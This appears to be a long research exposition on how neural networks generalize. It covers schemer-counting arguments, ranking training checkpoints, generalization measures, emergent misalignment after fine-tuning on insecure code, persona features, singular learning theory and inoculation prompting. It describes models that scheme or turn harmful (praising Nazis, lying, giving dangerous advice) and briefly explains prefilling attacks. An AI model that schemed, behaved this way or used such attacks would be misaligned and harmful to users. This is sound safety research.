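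This answer makes the counting method defensible but doesn't establish its conclusion, because once simplicity matters, a large number of possible schemers is not enough to make scheming likely. Suppose that about a thousand different goals would lead a model to scheme, and that a schemer takes 20 more bits to describe than a model with the intended goal. Each schemer then has about a millionth of the intended model's weight, and all of them together have about a thousandth. If a schemer takes only five more bits, together they outweigh the intended model about 32 to one. Nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth. Carlsmith notes that a schemer's description could be short because almost any goal will do, including a very simple one. But a schemer also has to keep working out how to please its trainers, and training may penalize the extra effort.

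Barzdukas and colleagues' mathematics makes the same point about reinforcement learning. In their idealized model, a mixture contains fixed policies with weights $w_i$ and expected rewards $r_i$, and $\bar r$ is the average reward of the mixture. Training adjusts a score $\eta_i$ for each policy, which determines its weight, at the rate

$$\frac{d\eta_i}{dt} = w_i\,(r_i - \bar r).$$

Policies that earn less than the best reward die out. If two policies tie for the best reward, the one that starts with more weight grows faster and its lead widens. So if a schemer and an honest model both earned full reward, their starting weights would decide between them. In a real system those weights would come from earlier training, so a developer who wants to influence the outcome has to act before reinforcement learning begins.

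Experiments can measure such preferences instead of assuming them. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents in one or two stages to find colored shapes in mazes, then had them choose between pairs of objects in 276 new environments. A simple ranking of objects for each agent correctly predicted the agent's more frequent choice in about 90% of the pairs held out from fitting. Goals from the first stage often persisted after the second, and reversing the order of the stages could change which goal an agent ended up pursuing. Brown and Young also built a model that predicts these preferences from the training history alone. These results suggest that agents do not acquire goals at random from those that fit their training.

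The regularities may still hold only in one set-up. Brown and Young's agents generally followed shape more than color. Langosco and colleagues' agent, which was trained to find a yellow line, followed color instead, choosing a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. Neither kind of agent could scheme, so to settle the dispute, researchers would need similar measurements on models that can. They couldn't rely on training scores, because both sides expect those to be excellent.

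## Choosing between training checkpoints that look equally good

Developers save copies of a language model, or *checkpoints*, at intervals during training. Late in training, successive checkpoints have almost the same next-token loss and benchmark scores, and developers usually continue with the last one. But two checkpoints of one model, like two separate models, can agree on the training distribution and behave differently elsewhere. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (Wen, Wu et al., 2026) measures how large these differences can be.

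They followed the 7- and 32-billion-parameter versions of OLMo 3, a family of language models whose developers release all the training data and intermediate checkpoints. They repeated most of the work on Apertus, another open family. All the checkpoints came from general *pre-training*, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. The data in this stage were randomly shuffled, so a change in the kind of text can't explain a difference between two checkpoints.

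### Six tests with a tempting wrong answer

Each test gives the model an easy pattern to follow and a question on which that pattern fails. The examples below are from the paper, slightly shortened.

| Test | What the prompt contains | Answer from the pattern | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flipped labels | Film reviews with reversed labels ("a great movie" is Negative), then a favorable review | Positive | Negative |
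| Repeated answers | Equations whose solution is always 83, then −25 = −41 + a | 83 | 16 |
| Successive answers | Sums whose answers run 1, 2, 3, then 68 − 60 | 4 | 8 |
| Surprising truths | Obvious truths and falsehoods, then "a day on Mercury lasts longer than a year on Mercury" | False | True |
| Intuitive answers | A bat and a ball cost 110 cents, and the bat costs 100 cents more. What does the ball cost? | 10 cents | 5 cents |
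| Hidden identity | About a hundred minor facts about an unnamed historical figure, then a question about his doctor | No fixed answer | The doctor's name |

In all but the last test, the researchers compared the probabilities the model gave to the two answers, so a badly formatted reply couldn't lower the score. A model with no preference would score about 50%. A score of 0% means the model preferred the tempting answer every time.

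On the successive-answers test with sums, the 32-billion-parameter model scored 81% after 2.17 trillion tokens of training, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. The test has 494 questions, so random variation in which questions were chosen would move a score of 81% by only about two percentage points. On the hidden-identity test for Adolf Hitler, the model could name him about 90% of the time from 2 trillion tokens onward, but its accuracy on follow-up questions swung between 20% and 95% at neighboring checkpoints. The smaller model was steadier on some tests because it kept failing them, such as a letter-counting test on which it stayed near 0% throughout pre-training.

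The loss and the scores on ordinary benchmarks showed none of this. A certificate for next-token loss would also have been practically the same for all three checkpoints, because it depends on the loss.

Wen and colleagues also tested for emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model harmful in other areas. The same fine-tuning on insecure code made some checkpoints measurably more misaligned and others slightly safer. They count a checkpoint as generalizing if it picks up the broader bad character. An assessor therefore shouldn't assume that the checkpoint that generalizes most strongly is the safest, since it may generalize from bad examples as readily as from good ones.

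### Noise, metrics and the optimizer

Measurement faults could cause such large swings, so Wen and colleagues checked for several. To rule out general noise, they ran the same kind of prompt on ten common data sets covering sentiment, topics, math problems and general knowledge. Those scores were stable across pre-training.

Accuracy might also have exaggerated small changes. If a model gives two answers almost equal probability, a tiny shift can turn a right answer into a wrong one. The researchers therefore tracked the probability of the correct answer minus that of the wrong one, and this swung as well. The model's probabilities had changed substantially, although the change inside the network may still have been modest. For example, if two competing rules were nearly equal in strength, a small change in either could lower the probability of the correct answer from 87.5% to 12.5%.

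The *optimizer*, the procedure that updates the weights during training, can also make a network bounce around a good solution. To test this, the researchers restored the optimizer's saved state at one checkpoint and trained for one more step with several batch sizes and learning rates, which hardly changed the answers. This rules out jitter from one step to the next, but not slower drift. The checkpoints in the 81% example are 20 billion tokens apart, or thousands of steps at the batch sizes common for models of this size. Averaging the weights of five checkpoints along the curve should cancel out some of this drift. It reduced the swings but did not remove them.

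Wen and colleagues suggest that general and shallow ways of solving a problem compete for limited space in the network, and that the most recent training data determines which one prevails. They tested part of this by continuing to train one checkpoint on selected data. Data that had favored pattern-copying in the original run pushed the model toward copying, and data that had favored solving the sums had the opposite effect. With randomly chosen data, the score kept fluctuating. This is evidence for a causal explanation, because the researchers changed the suspected cause and got the predicted effect. However, they describe the experiment as small and preliminary, and they measured the effect on the same test they had used to select the data, so it doesn't show that the selected data would improve generalization on other tasks.

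### Did the small tests pick a better model?

Wen and colleagues examined whether a developer can use tests like these, which take little compute, to decide which checkpoint to develop further. They picked two OLMo 3 checkpoints, one from 4.5 trillion tokens into training that did consistently well on the tests and one from 4.9 trillion that did consistently badly. They gave both the same further training and compared the results on tasks outside that training.

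After further training on math, the 4.5-trillion checkpoint scored 36.3% on GPQA, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions, and the other scored 29.8%. After broader training on 50,000 examples, 1,000 of them safety examples, the researchers tried prefilling attacks, in which an attacker writes the first words of the model's answer, such as an agreement to help with a harmful request, and lets the model continue. The 4.5-trillion checkpoint scored 53% for robustness and the other 21%. It also did better than the final checkpoints of pre-training and of *mid-training*, the stage that follows, so a developer who continued from the last checkpoint by default would have ended up with a less robust model.

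The difference on GPQA is less certain than the one on attacks. Random guessing scores 25%, so both models are near the bottom of the scale. The main version of GPQA has 448 questions, and a harder subset that many developers use has 198. If we treat the two scores as independent, the 95% margin of error on their difference is about 6 points with 448 questions and 9 points with 198. The measured difference of 6.5 points is slightly above the first margin and below the second. The 32-point gap on attacks is too large to come from sampling error on any reasonably sized test.

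It is harder to rule out chance in fine-tuning as a cause of the difference between checkpoints. McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned copies of BERT on the same data, and the copies generalized very differently. An assessor would therefore want several fine-tuning runs from each checkpoint before attributing the whole difference to pre-training.

The original comparison also had only two checkpoints, so a useless test would have put the better one first half of the time. Wen and colleagues added more checkpoints from around those two, and the 4.5-trillion one still generalized best, which makes luck a less likely explanation. But they had chosen the original two for their extreme and consistent scores, which most checkpoints don't have. On the flipped-label test, the correlation across checkpoints between two collections of film reviews, SST-2 and IMDB, was only 0.43, and the correlation between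 sentiment and topic classification was near zero. The correlation between paraphrased versions of the same reviews was high, so the individual scores aren't random, but they don't measure one general quality of a checkpoint. Two developers who each used a different small test would often pick different checkpoints, though the larger models were more consistent across data sets.

This is promising evidence that small tests can reveal differences between checkpoints that loss doesn't. To find out how often the better-scoring checkpoint is really better, researchers would have to put many checkpoints through the same further training and compare their ranking afterward with their ranking on the small tests.

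### Scoring an order with four networks

Researchers who study generalization have made such comparisons for years, usually with image classifiers. They compute some property of each trained network and check whether it ranks the networks correctly. Suppose a developer has four networks, and a lower score on the property should mean a smaller generalization gap.

| Network | Generalization gap | Score |
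|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 10 |
| B | 4% | 30 |
| C | 6% | 20 |
| D | 8% | 40 |

Four networks form six pairs. The scores put five pairs in the right order and reverse one, B and C, so Kendall's tau is

$$\tau = \frac{5 - 1}{6} \approx 0.67.$$

Without ties, the share of pairs that the score orders correctly is $(1+\tau)/2$, which is five sixths here. A tau of 0 means the score orders pairs no better than chance.

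Which pair the scores reverse can matter a lot to a developer, but it doesn't affect tau. If the scores had reversed A and B instead, tau would still be 0.67, but she would have picked B, whose gap is twice as large as A's.

### Measures computed from the network itself

*Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues, 2019), the first large study of this kind, ranked networks by their generalization gap on CIFAR-10. It used three values for each of seven settings, including depth, width and learning rate, which gave $3^7 = 2{,}187$ networks. It trained each one to about the same training loss, because differences in loss would otherwise have predicted much of the ranking.

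Of the more than 40 measures tested, those based on *sharpness*, the opposite of flatness, did best. The best one measured how much the weights could change, relative to their size, before the training error reached 10%. Its tau was 0.484, so it ordered about 74% of pairs correctly. Another measure, taken from a well-known generalization bound, multiplies together the largest amount by which each layer can stretch its input. Its tau was −0.537, so it ordered only 23% of pairs correctly, and a developer would have done better to reverse its ranking. For comparison, someone who knew every true gap to within a standard error of two percentage points would have had a tau of 0.714.

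A crude measure can get a decent tau. Jiang and colleagues imagined one that detects a network's depth and otherwise guesses. It would score 0.362 on their networks, even though it would be useless for comparing two networks of equal depth. They therefore also calculated tau within groups of networks that differed in only one setting, and averaged the results. On this average, the depth detector scored 0.11 and the best sharpness measure scored 0.516.

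The average still combined strong and weak results. The sharpness measure scored 0.824 for changes in depth but 0.148 for changes in *dropout*, a technique that switches off random parts of the network during training. A score of 0.148 means the measure was right for about 57% of pairs. The rule of thumb that more dropout means a smaller gap scored 0.969, so a developer deciding how much dropout to use would have done far better with that rule.

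Dziugaite and colleagues ranked the same quantity but discarded comparisons in which the difference between two networks was within the noise. For changes in width, this left only 328 of 4,000 comparisons, so in most cases there was no real order to predict. Most measures correctly predicted the effect of more training data. When depth changed, no measure did much better than chance on average on CIFAR-10, although Jiang and colleagues had found several that did well. The two groups had trained different networks, and most of Jiang and colleagues' used dropout while none of the later ones did. A measure that does well on one collection of networks may therefore not do well on another, even when both were trained on the same images.

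### A score that moves while the error stands still

A measure can also change during training while the network's accuracy stays about the same, which is a problem for a developer comparing two checkpoints. *Position: Many generalization measures for deep learning are fragile* (Zhang and Louis, 2025) demonstrates this with the *path norm*. One computes it by multiplying the weights along each route from input to output, squaring the products, adding them up and taking the square root. Many researchers consider it one of the best measures based on the size of the weights.

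They trained a standard image network, ResNet-50, on FashionMNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing. After the network had learned every training picture, the path norm slowly fell under stochastic gradient descent, a common optimizer, but kept rising under Adam, another optimizer. The test error stayed in a similar range with both optimizers. A developer who preferred the lower path norm would therefore pick a later checkpoint with stochastic gradient descent and an earlier one with Adam, with little difference in accuracy to justify either choice.

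Small changes to the training settings had equally large effects. As the researchers increased the amount of training data, the path norm under gradient descent started near 100,000 and fell steadily. With Adam at the same learning rate, it fluctuated around 0.1. When they cut Adam's learning rate to a tenth, the norm started between 100,000 and a million and fell by a factor of about 10,000 as the data grew. These changes barely affected the test error.

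A PAC-Bayes measure with a good reputation was less sensitive to the settings, but it had nearly the same value for handwritten digits, clothing and CIFAR-10 photographs, which differ greatly in difficulty. Zhang and Louis also examined the compression bounds that Lotfi and others had published for image classifiers in 2022. The complexity penalty hardly changed as the training set grew. Much of the bound came from the training error of the compressed network, which was large and close to its test error. The bound was valid and tight, but its tightness didn't show that the complexity term had identified why the original network generalized. (The certificates for safety judges had a related weakness as a ranking, since they favored the less accurate judges.)

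Zhang and Louis accept that a good measure should depend on the optimizer, since the choice of optimizer can change what a network learns, but they argue that a measure shouldn't change much when the predictions and the error stay nearly the same. They recommend that anyone who proposes a measure report how it responds to changes in the training settings, to harder data and to continued training after the training error reaches zero. These checks would catch many bad measures, but a stable measure can still be a bad one. Zhang and Louis found that counting parameters is almost perfectly stable, yet in Jiang and colleagues' experiments a parameter count ranked networks worse than chance.

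The bound that Zhang and Louis prefer has a similar limit. It estimates how likely a network with random weights is to fit the training data, and it correctly reflects how hard a data set is. But it doesn't depend on the optimizer or on how training went, so it can't help a developer choose between two training methods for the same network and data.

### Combining sharpness with complexity

One reason simple measures fail is that many different weights can define the same network. In a common type of network, multiplying one layer's weights by ten and dividing the next layer's by ten leaves every prediction unchanged, but it can greatly change the sharpness. Shoham, Mor-Yosef and Avron (2025), in *Flatness After All?*, propose a measure that is less easily distorted. If $h_1, h_2, \dots$ are the curvatures of the loss in different directions, and $\lambda$ is the strength of *weight decay*,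 which pulls the weights toward zero during training, their measure is

$$\sum_i \frac{h_i}{h_i + \lambda}.$$

A direction with a curvature far above $\lambda$ counts as almost one, and a direction with a curvature far below it counts as almost zero. Multiplying an already high curvature by ten therefore hardly changes the total. Under certain conditions, this sum, suitably scaled, gives the expected gap in loss and not just a ranking of the checkpoints. The main condition is that the model be *calibrated*, meaning that its stated probabilities match how often it is right. Shoham and colleagues report that the estimate remains reliable for uncalibrated models if they aren't overly confident, but a model that makes confident mistakes is the kind that would worry an assessor.

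In *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) predict which of two networks has the smaller gap, defined as test loss minus training loss. They predict a smaller gap for one network only if both its sharpness and its complexity are lower, and they make no prediction if the two measures disagree. They then count how often the predictions are wrong. Random guessing would be wrong half of the time.

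The combinations did much better than most single measures. The most consistent ones combined sharpness, measured with random changes to the weights of about half each weight's size, and complexity, measured by the size of the network's outputs on a fixed set of examples. One of these was wrong on 1.5% of its predictions for a standard image network, and on 2.1% when the researchers pooled four architectures. For one network, with complexity measured by the size of the weights, replacing infinitesimal changes with large ones cut the error rate from 49.5% to 3.4%.

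But the same combination was wrong 31.3% of the time for WideResNet, another image network, when it lacked *batch normalization*, which rescales the signals passing through the layers. Even the best of the 16 combinations was wrong 27.7% of the time on that network. Cheng and colleagues leave open whether better measurements would help or whether some other factor is missing. This is a serious gap for a developer with a new architecture, because she can't tell in advance whether the method's error rate on her network will be closer to 2% or 31%. The method also gives her no answer if one of her two best candidates does better on sharpness and the other does better on complexity.

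Language model checkpoints have so far been even harder to rank this way. Wen and colleagues tested whether several measures of complexity, based on a model's internal activity and its training gradients, predicted success on their small tests. The measures' average correlations with success were between 0.35 and 0.56 in absolute value. However, they had picked the best layer for each measure after seeing the results, and even random numbers reached 0.4 when given the same advantage. The correlation for a single measure could be strongly positive at one layer and strongly negative at another. Some checkpoints that generalized well were simple by these measures and others were complex. For now, running the small tests is a better way to choose a checkpoint than examining its weights.

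### Does the same model stay ahead after a shift?

All these researchers except Wen and colleagues compared their measures with error or loss on fresh examples from the training distribution. An assessor who worries about a new situation needs to know how the checkpoints rank in that situation. The ranking is often the same as on the training distribution. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) compared accuracy on the training distribution with accuracy after a shift for a wide range of models. It found strong correlations on variants of two standard photograph collections, on satellite images, on wildlife pictures and on a synthetic task about the position of objects. The correlations held across architectures, training-set sizes and lengths of training. They were also more precise than theories of distribution shift would lead one to expect. Ben-David and colleagues'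 bound, for example, usually allows almost any result for neural networks.

This helps a developer choose between a weak model and a strong one, but not between two that look equally good. Suppose that accuracy after a shift rises by 0.8 points for each point of accuracy on the training distribution, and that models scatter around this line with a standard deviation of 2 points. If the scatter is normally distributed, a model that is 10 points ahead before the shift will still be ahead after it 99.8% of the time, while a model that is half a point ahead will stay ahead only 56% of the time. For checkpoints with the same accuracy before the shift, the line predicts the same accuracy after it, so any real difference between them is in the scatter, which the line can't predict.

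The correlation is weak for some shifts. Miller and colleagues report this for some artificial corruptions of CIFAR-10 and for Camelyon17, a data set of tissue images in which the shifted test images come from hospitals that supplied no training images. They propose a simple mathematical model in which the strength of the correlation depends on how the shift changes the spread of the data and the relationships between its features.

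Shifts that break a shortcut can even reverse how models rank. Suppose two models judge film reviews entirely by the sentiment they learned in pre-training and ignore the examples in the prompt. One is right on 90% of ordinary reviews and the other on 95%. If the examples in the prompt flip the labels, their scores become 10% and 5%.

Before using ordinary accuracy to rank models for a new setting, a developer should ask whether the models could be relying on a shortcut that works in training but fails in that setting. A change of camera or photographer may leave the useful features intact, but a coin in a new place, a deliberately misleading prompt, or an attacker who looks for the shortcut will not. For changes like the last three, the developer needs test results from the new setting or something close to it. Wen and colleagues' tests are an early attempt to provide such results with few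 resources.

### The safest of five

A ranking can be useful even if it is only moderately reliable. Suppose one of two models gives harmful answers to 1% of messages and the other to 3%. A developer who picks at random gets an average rate of 2%. If she uses a measure that identifies the safer one 74% of the time, the average falls to about 1.5%. She can also rank checkpoints before spending money on further training, when nobody can certify the final model because it doesn't exist yet.

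But we can't tell from the order how safe any of the models is. Suppose five models have harmful-answer rates of 0.8%, 1.1%, 1.5%, 2.0% and 3.1%, and the limit is 0.1%. A perfect ranking would put the first model on top, even though its rate is eight times the limit. If all five rates were a hundred times lower, the ranking would be the same, but every model would meet the limit. In a real example, the better OLMo 3 checkpoint had a robustness score of 53%, more than twice the other's, but a product that has to resist prefilling attacks would need a far higher score.

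To check the limit, the developer still has to count failures, but a ranking can reduce the number of trials she needs. By the rule of three, showing a failure rate below one in a thousand takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. If she tests all five models and releases any that passes, she has to divide $\delta$ by five to account for the five chances of a lucky pass, which raises the requirement to about 4,600 trials per model, or 23,000 in total. If she instead uses other evidence to pick one model and tests only that one on fresh examples, 3,000 are enough. A poor ranking makes her chosen model more likely to fail the test, but it doesn't weaken the certificate if the model passes.

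## A model trained on insecure code that became harmful elsewhere

A developer can count or rank only the failures she has thought to test for. In February 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported a failure that hardly anyone would have tested for. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI chat model, on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code containing a security flaw. The users in these examples had not asked for flawed code, and the answers did not mention the flaws.

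The researchers then asked the model questions that had nothing to do with programming, such as "How do I make a quick buck?" About 20% of its answers to eight selected questions were harmful, while the original GPT-4o gave none. The fine-tuned model praised Nazis, gave dangerous medical advice and lied about facts. Betley and colleagues called this *emergent misalignment*.

Betley's group found the effect by accident, as Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) note in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. Before publishing, the group asked other researchers to rate how surprising each of many possible results would be, and they rated the real results as highly surprising.

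Two controls narrowed down the cause. A model fine-tuned on secure code stayed harmless, so fine-tuning on code was not enough to produce the effect. In the other control, the training answers contained flawed code, but the users had asked for it, for example to teach a security class. That model also answered the unrelated questions harmlessly. The effect seemed to depend on giving flawed code to users who hadn't asked for it.

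Other groups soon found the effect in many more settings. At OpenAI, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, produced it with wrong advice about health, law and car maintenance, and also by reinforcement learning with a grader that rewarded wrong answers. A reward is a single number and contains far less information than a written answer, so they inferred that broad misalignment must be easy to specify. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, produced it with harmless examples that only expressed unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos.

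The size of the effect depends heavily on details of the data. Li and colleagues rewrote several datasets so that the same content appeared either as requests for advice or as code, and the code versions caused 52.5% less misalignment on average. The starting model also matters. Wen and colleagues found that the same insecure code made some OLMo 3 checkpoints slightly safer.

### Why a certificate on the code would have missed it

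Suppose the researchers had kept 1,000 coding requests out of training, and the model had answered every one with the kind of code in its training data. By the rule of three, its failure rate on such requests would be below 0.3% with 95% confidence. This bound would hold both for a model that writes insecure code but is otherwise helpful and for one that is malicious on every subject. The two models differ only on inputs outside the coding data, so this is another case of underspecification.

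A certificate that counted security flaws would at least have revealed a problem, because nearly every program had a flaw. But it would have given about the same result for the model whose users had asked for the flaws, even though the two models answered the unrelated questions very differently.

A good score on the fine-tuning data can be a bad sign. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned several models on narrow harmful datasets. In most cases, misalignment on other subjects increased as the training loss fell. In those cases, a certificate for next-token loss would have improved while the model became more harmful.

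The developer could have found the problem by asking the model a few questions unrelated to code. If 20% of its answers to such questions are harmful, eight answers have an 83% chance of including at least one harmful one. She didn't need a better bound to run this test. She only needed to know that she should run it, which she could have learned from an explanation of what fine-tuning changes in a model.

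### A "toxic persona" in the model's activity

Wang and colleagues looked for the explanation inside GPT-4o using a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at any time. Each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of possible activity, so researchers can strengthen or weaken it while the model runs.

They began with 2.1 million features and picked the 1,000 whose activity had increased most in the misaligned models. They then strengthened each of these in the original GPT-4o and kept the ten that made it most misaligned while its answers stayed coherent. The most effective one usually activates on toxic speech by morally questionable characters, so the researchers called it the "toxic persona" feature. Several of the others activate on sarcasm.

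Weakening these features reduced misalignment in models that had become misaligned through different datasets, which suggests that the features were part of the cause. This is better evidence than the finding that strengthening them made GPT-4o misaligned, because the researchers had selected the features for that effect.

Wang and colleagues propose that a model learns to imitate many characters in pre-training, including malicious ones. During fine-tuning on insecure code, strengthening a malicious character lowers the loss because it makes flawed code more likely. The model also takes on that character's other bad behavior. Some reasoning models they trained on wrong answers mentioned a "bad boy persona" in their written reasoning.

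The toxic-persona feature also gave early warning of misalignment. In mixtures of good and bad data, its activity rose substantially when only 5% of the examples were bad. Misalignment appeared in the researchers' tests only at higher shares, around 25% for health advice and 75% for code. Wang and colleagues knew which feature to watch because they had already studied misaligned models, but in a further check that used only the fine-tuning data, they found it among the 100 features whose activity increased most.

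They also reversed the effect by fine-tuning the misaligned model on only 120 examples of secure code, after which just 0.1% of its answers were harmful. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) gives a reason for caution about such quick recoveries. In its experiments, a few good examples also seemed to erase misalignment almost at once, but this was largely because the good and bad examples had different lengths. After matching the lengths, the researchers could repeatedly make the models misaligned and then aligned again.

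### Is it really a change of character?

Li and colleagues reject the idea that the model switches to a generally evil character. They took 822 ordinary user prompts that a model could answer in a harmful way. Before fine-tuning, they used the original model's internal activity to measure how far each prompt was from the center of the fine-tuning data. After fine-tuning, prompts closer to the data drew more evil answers. The average rank correlation between distance and evilness was −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset, compared with −0.07 for the original models.

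A developer could calculate the distances before fine-tuning and test the closest prompts first. But her results would be less precise than she might expect from the correlation of −0.73, because Li and colleagues averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 prompts, which removes much of the noise, and reported the layer where the correlation was strongest.

To compare this with a change of character, the researchers told the original models to act evil. If fine-tuning had the same effect as this instruction, the correlation with distance should have been similar. It averaged −0.08 for four instructed models and −0.75 for the same four after fine-tuning on insecure code. But the instructed models varied widely, from −0.66 to +0.69, and OLMo's correlation was practically the same either way. So this comparison is weaker evidence against the persona account than the averages suggest.

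A second experiment is harder to reconcile with one shared character. The researchers fine-tuned an OLMo model on bad medical advice, after which 4.48% of its answers were misaligned. They identified a direction in its activity associated with misaligned answers, and removing that direction lowered the rate to 1.30%. When they instead removed from the medical-advice model a direction taken from an OLMo model trained on insecure code, the rate rose to 15.28%. If both models had the same evil character, removing the second direction should have lowered the rate too.

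Some form of the persona account could still be right. Wang and colleagues had already found that the insecure-code model had the most distinctive pattern of active features, and they never claimed that a single feature explained everything. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, suggest that models learn "conditional personas", which appear only in some contexts. This would explain why prompts similar to the training data are more dangerous. But a persona that appears only with some prompts is harder to test for, because an assessor has to know which prompts bring it out.

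### Why training might prefer the broad solution

None of this explains why fine-tuning didn't produce a model that writes flawed code but is otherwise helpful. Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues investigated this by training such a narrow model. Training on the harmful examples alone didn't produce one, so they added a penalty for changing the model's answers on other subjects.

They found that the broad solution was more *efficient*, because it reached the same loss with a smaller change to the weights, and more *stable*, because random changes to the weights raised its loss less. When they removed the penalty and continued training the narrow model, it drifted back toward the broad solution. This last experiment is the most informative because it shows where training leads without the penalty.

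Zhang and colleagues also looked for the narrow solution, by varying how the learning rate changed during training. They fine-tuned one 32-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice under several schedules. No schedule gave much better behavior elsewhere at the same or a lower training loss. This is consistent with Turner and Soligo's findings, but as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, all their runs may have ended up at the same solution.

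Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, describe a theory that gives a preference for simple solutions an exact form. *Singular learning theory*, developed by the mathematician Sumio Watanabe, applies to models in which many parameter settings produce the same behavior, as they do in neural networks. It assumes a Bayesian learner, which spreads probability over all parameter settings and moves it toward those that fit the data better. For a group of similar settings around one solution, the theory gives a cost of approximately

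$$n\,\ell + \lambda \log n,$$

where $n$ is the number of samples, $\ell$ is the solution's average loss and $\lambda$ is its *local learning coefficient*, a measure of complexity. The learner's probability for a solution is proportional to $e^{-\text{cost}}$, so it favors the solution with the lowest cost.

The coefficient $\lambda$ describes how many parameter settings near a solution perform almost as well. The volume of settings whose loss is within $\varepsilon$ of the solution's loss shrinks in proportion to $\varepsilon^\lambda$. For a model with one parameter $w$ and a loss of $w^2$, the loss is below 0.0001 only when $w$ is between −0.01 and 0.01, and $\lambda$ is 1/2. If the loss is $w^4$, the range is ten times wider and $\lambda$ is 1/4. Directions in which the loss doesn't change at all add nothing to $\lambda$, so a network with billions of parameters can still be simple in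 the sense of having a small $\lambda$.

This also explains the second term, $\lambda \log n$. With $n$ samples, it is hard to tell apart settings whose average losses differ by less than $1/n$. The volume of settings whose average loss is within $1/n$ of the lowest is proportional to $(1/n)^\lambda$, and the negative logarithm of $(1/n)^\lambda$ is $\lambda \log n$.

### A worse fit that wins until 104,000 samples

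Suppose one solution is simple, with a loss of 0.11 and a $\lambda$ of 10, while another fits the data better, with a loss of 0.10, but is more complex, with a $\lambda$ of 100.

| Samples | Cost of the simple solution | Cost of the complex solution | Favored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 179 | 791 | Simple |
| 10,000 | 1,192 | 1,921 | Simple |
| 104,000 | 11,556 | 11,555 | About equal |
| 1,000,000 | 110,138 | 101,382 | Complex |

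The two penalties are equal when $0.01\,n = 90 \log n$, which happens at about 104,000 samples. The change is abrupt. At 100,000 samples, the simple solution is still about $e^{36}$ times more likely than the complex one, and at 108,000 the complex one is more likely by about the same factor. The formula leaves out some smaller terms, but they would have to be large to move the threshold far, since changing the difference between the penalties by 10 moves it by only about 1,100 samples.

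A developer who wants the complex solution could have perfectly correct data but too little of it, and so get the wrong model. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues worry about this for human values, which may require many exceptions and fine distinctions, while a simpler rule gets most of the training examples right. They add that compressing a model to run on a phone may make the problem worse, because compression trades some accuracy for simplicity.

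With insecure code, the two solutions fit the training data equally well, so the loss terms cancel. If the broad solution has the lower $\lambda$, the Bayesian learner favors it at every sample size, and more examples of insecure code strengthen the preference. To reverse it, a developer would need examples on which the broad solution does worse, such as harmless conversations about other subjects. Turner and Soligo's finding that the broad solution is more stable is consistent with this, because a solution with a lower $\lambda$ has a larger volume of parameters around it with nearly the same loss. But they didn't measure $\lambda$, so the connection is only suggestive.

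One objection is that developers train networks by gradient descent, which follows one path through the parameter settings and need not end up where a Bayesian learner would put most of its probability. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues accept this but point to experiments by Carroll and others on small transformers trained on regression problems. During training, these networks first approached a general solution with a low estimated $\lambda$ and later moved to a memorizing solution with a higher one. A Bayesian learner would move between these solutions in the same order as it received more data.

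In the talk *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, Jesse Hoogland defends the strategy of deriving predictions for a Bayesian learner and checking them in networks trained by gradient descent. This is a reasonable way to use an idealized theory, but it supports only the predictions that someone has checked.

Joar Skalse, another AI safety researcher, has objected that the theory doesn't specify which functions are simple. It shows that a learner favors a low $\lambda$, but not that the behaviors with a low $\lambda$ are the ones people would consider sensible. One could design a family of models that satisfies the same theorems but favors useless functions.

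Defenders of singular learning theory can reply that researchers can estimate $\lambda$ for a trained network, so they don't have to rely on intuition about what is simple. Hoogland also compares $\lambda$ to the length of the program a network has learned. These replies help someone comparing two trained networks, but not a developer who wants to predict what fine-tuning will do. To predict emergent misalignment, she would have needed to know in advance that "be malicious" was simpler for GPT-4o than "write flawed code but be helpful otherwise". That is plausible for a model trained on many stories about villains, but not for an untrained network. The theory can express this difference, but so far no one can use it to calculate beforehand which behavior is simpler for a given model.

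### Telling the model to be evil during training

Researchers proposed all these accounts after they knew about emergent misalignment, so the fact that the accounts fit it is weak evidence for them. An account gains more support if it correctly predicts the effect of a new change to the training. Li and colleagues' account did this on a small scale. Their distances suggested that the format of the data might matter, and changing the format did change the amount of misalignment.

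In Betley's control with the teaching requests, flawed code did less damage when the user had asked for it. This suggested that stating a reason for bad behavior in other training data would also keep that behavior from spreading. In October 2025, two groups tested this method, called *inoculation prompting*.

Tan and colleagues put the sentence "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before each training example and left it out when they tested the models. This greatly reduced misalignment after training on insecure code, answers that exploited flaws in how a task was scored, and unpopular tastes. The models still learned the narrow behavior, so the sentence mainly affected how far that behavior spread.

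Tan and colleagues attribute this to how surprising the training data is to the model. During fine-tuning, the push to make a token more likely is proportional to $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the model already gives it. If an instruction raises $p$ from 1% to 90%, the push falls from 0.99 to 0.1. A model that already follows the instruction needs to change little to fit the example, so it also changes less when the instruction is absent.

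Two of their experiments support this. They wrote a placebo prompt that closely resembled an effective one but didn't mention flaws in the code, and it failed to prevent misalignment. They also taught a small model to answer in Spanish when told "You are Bob". When they next trained it on Spanish answers in capital letters, the prompt "You are Bob" kept it from learning to speak Spanish in general. The same prompt had no such effect on a model that hadn't learned that Bob answers in Spanish. A similar experiment with a character who wrote in capitals worked less well.

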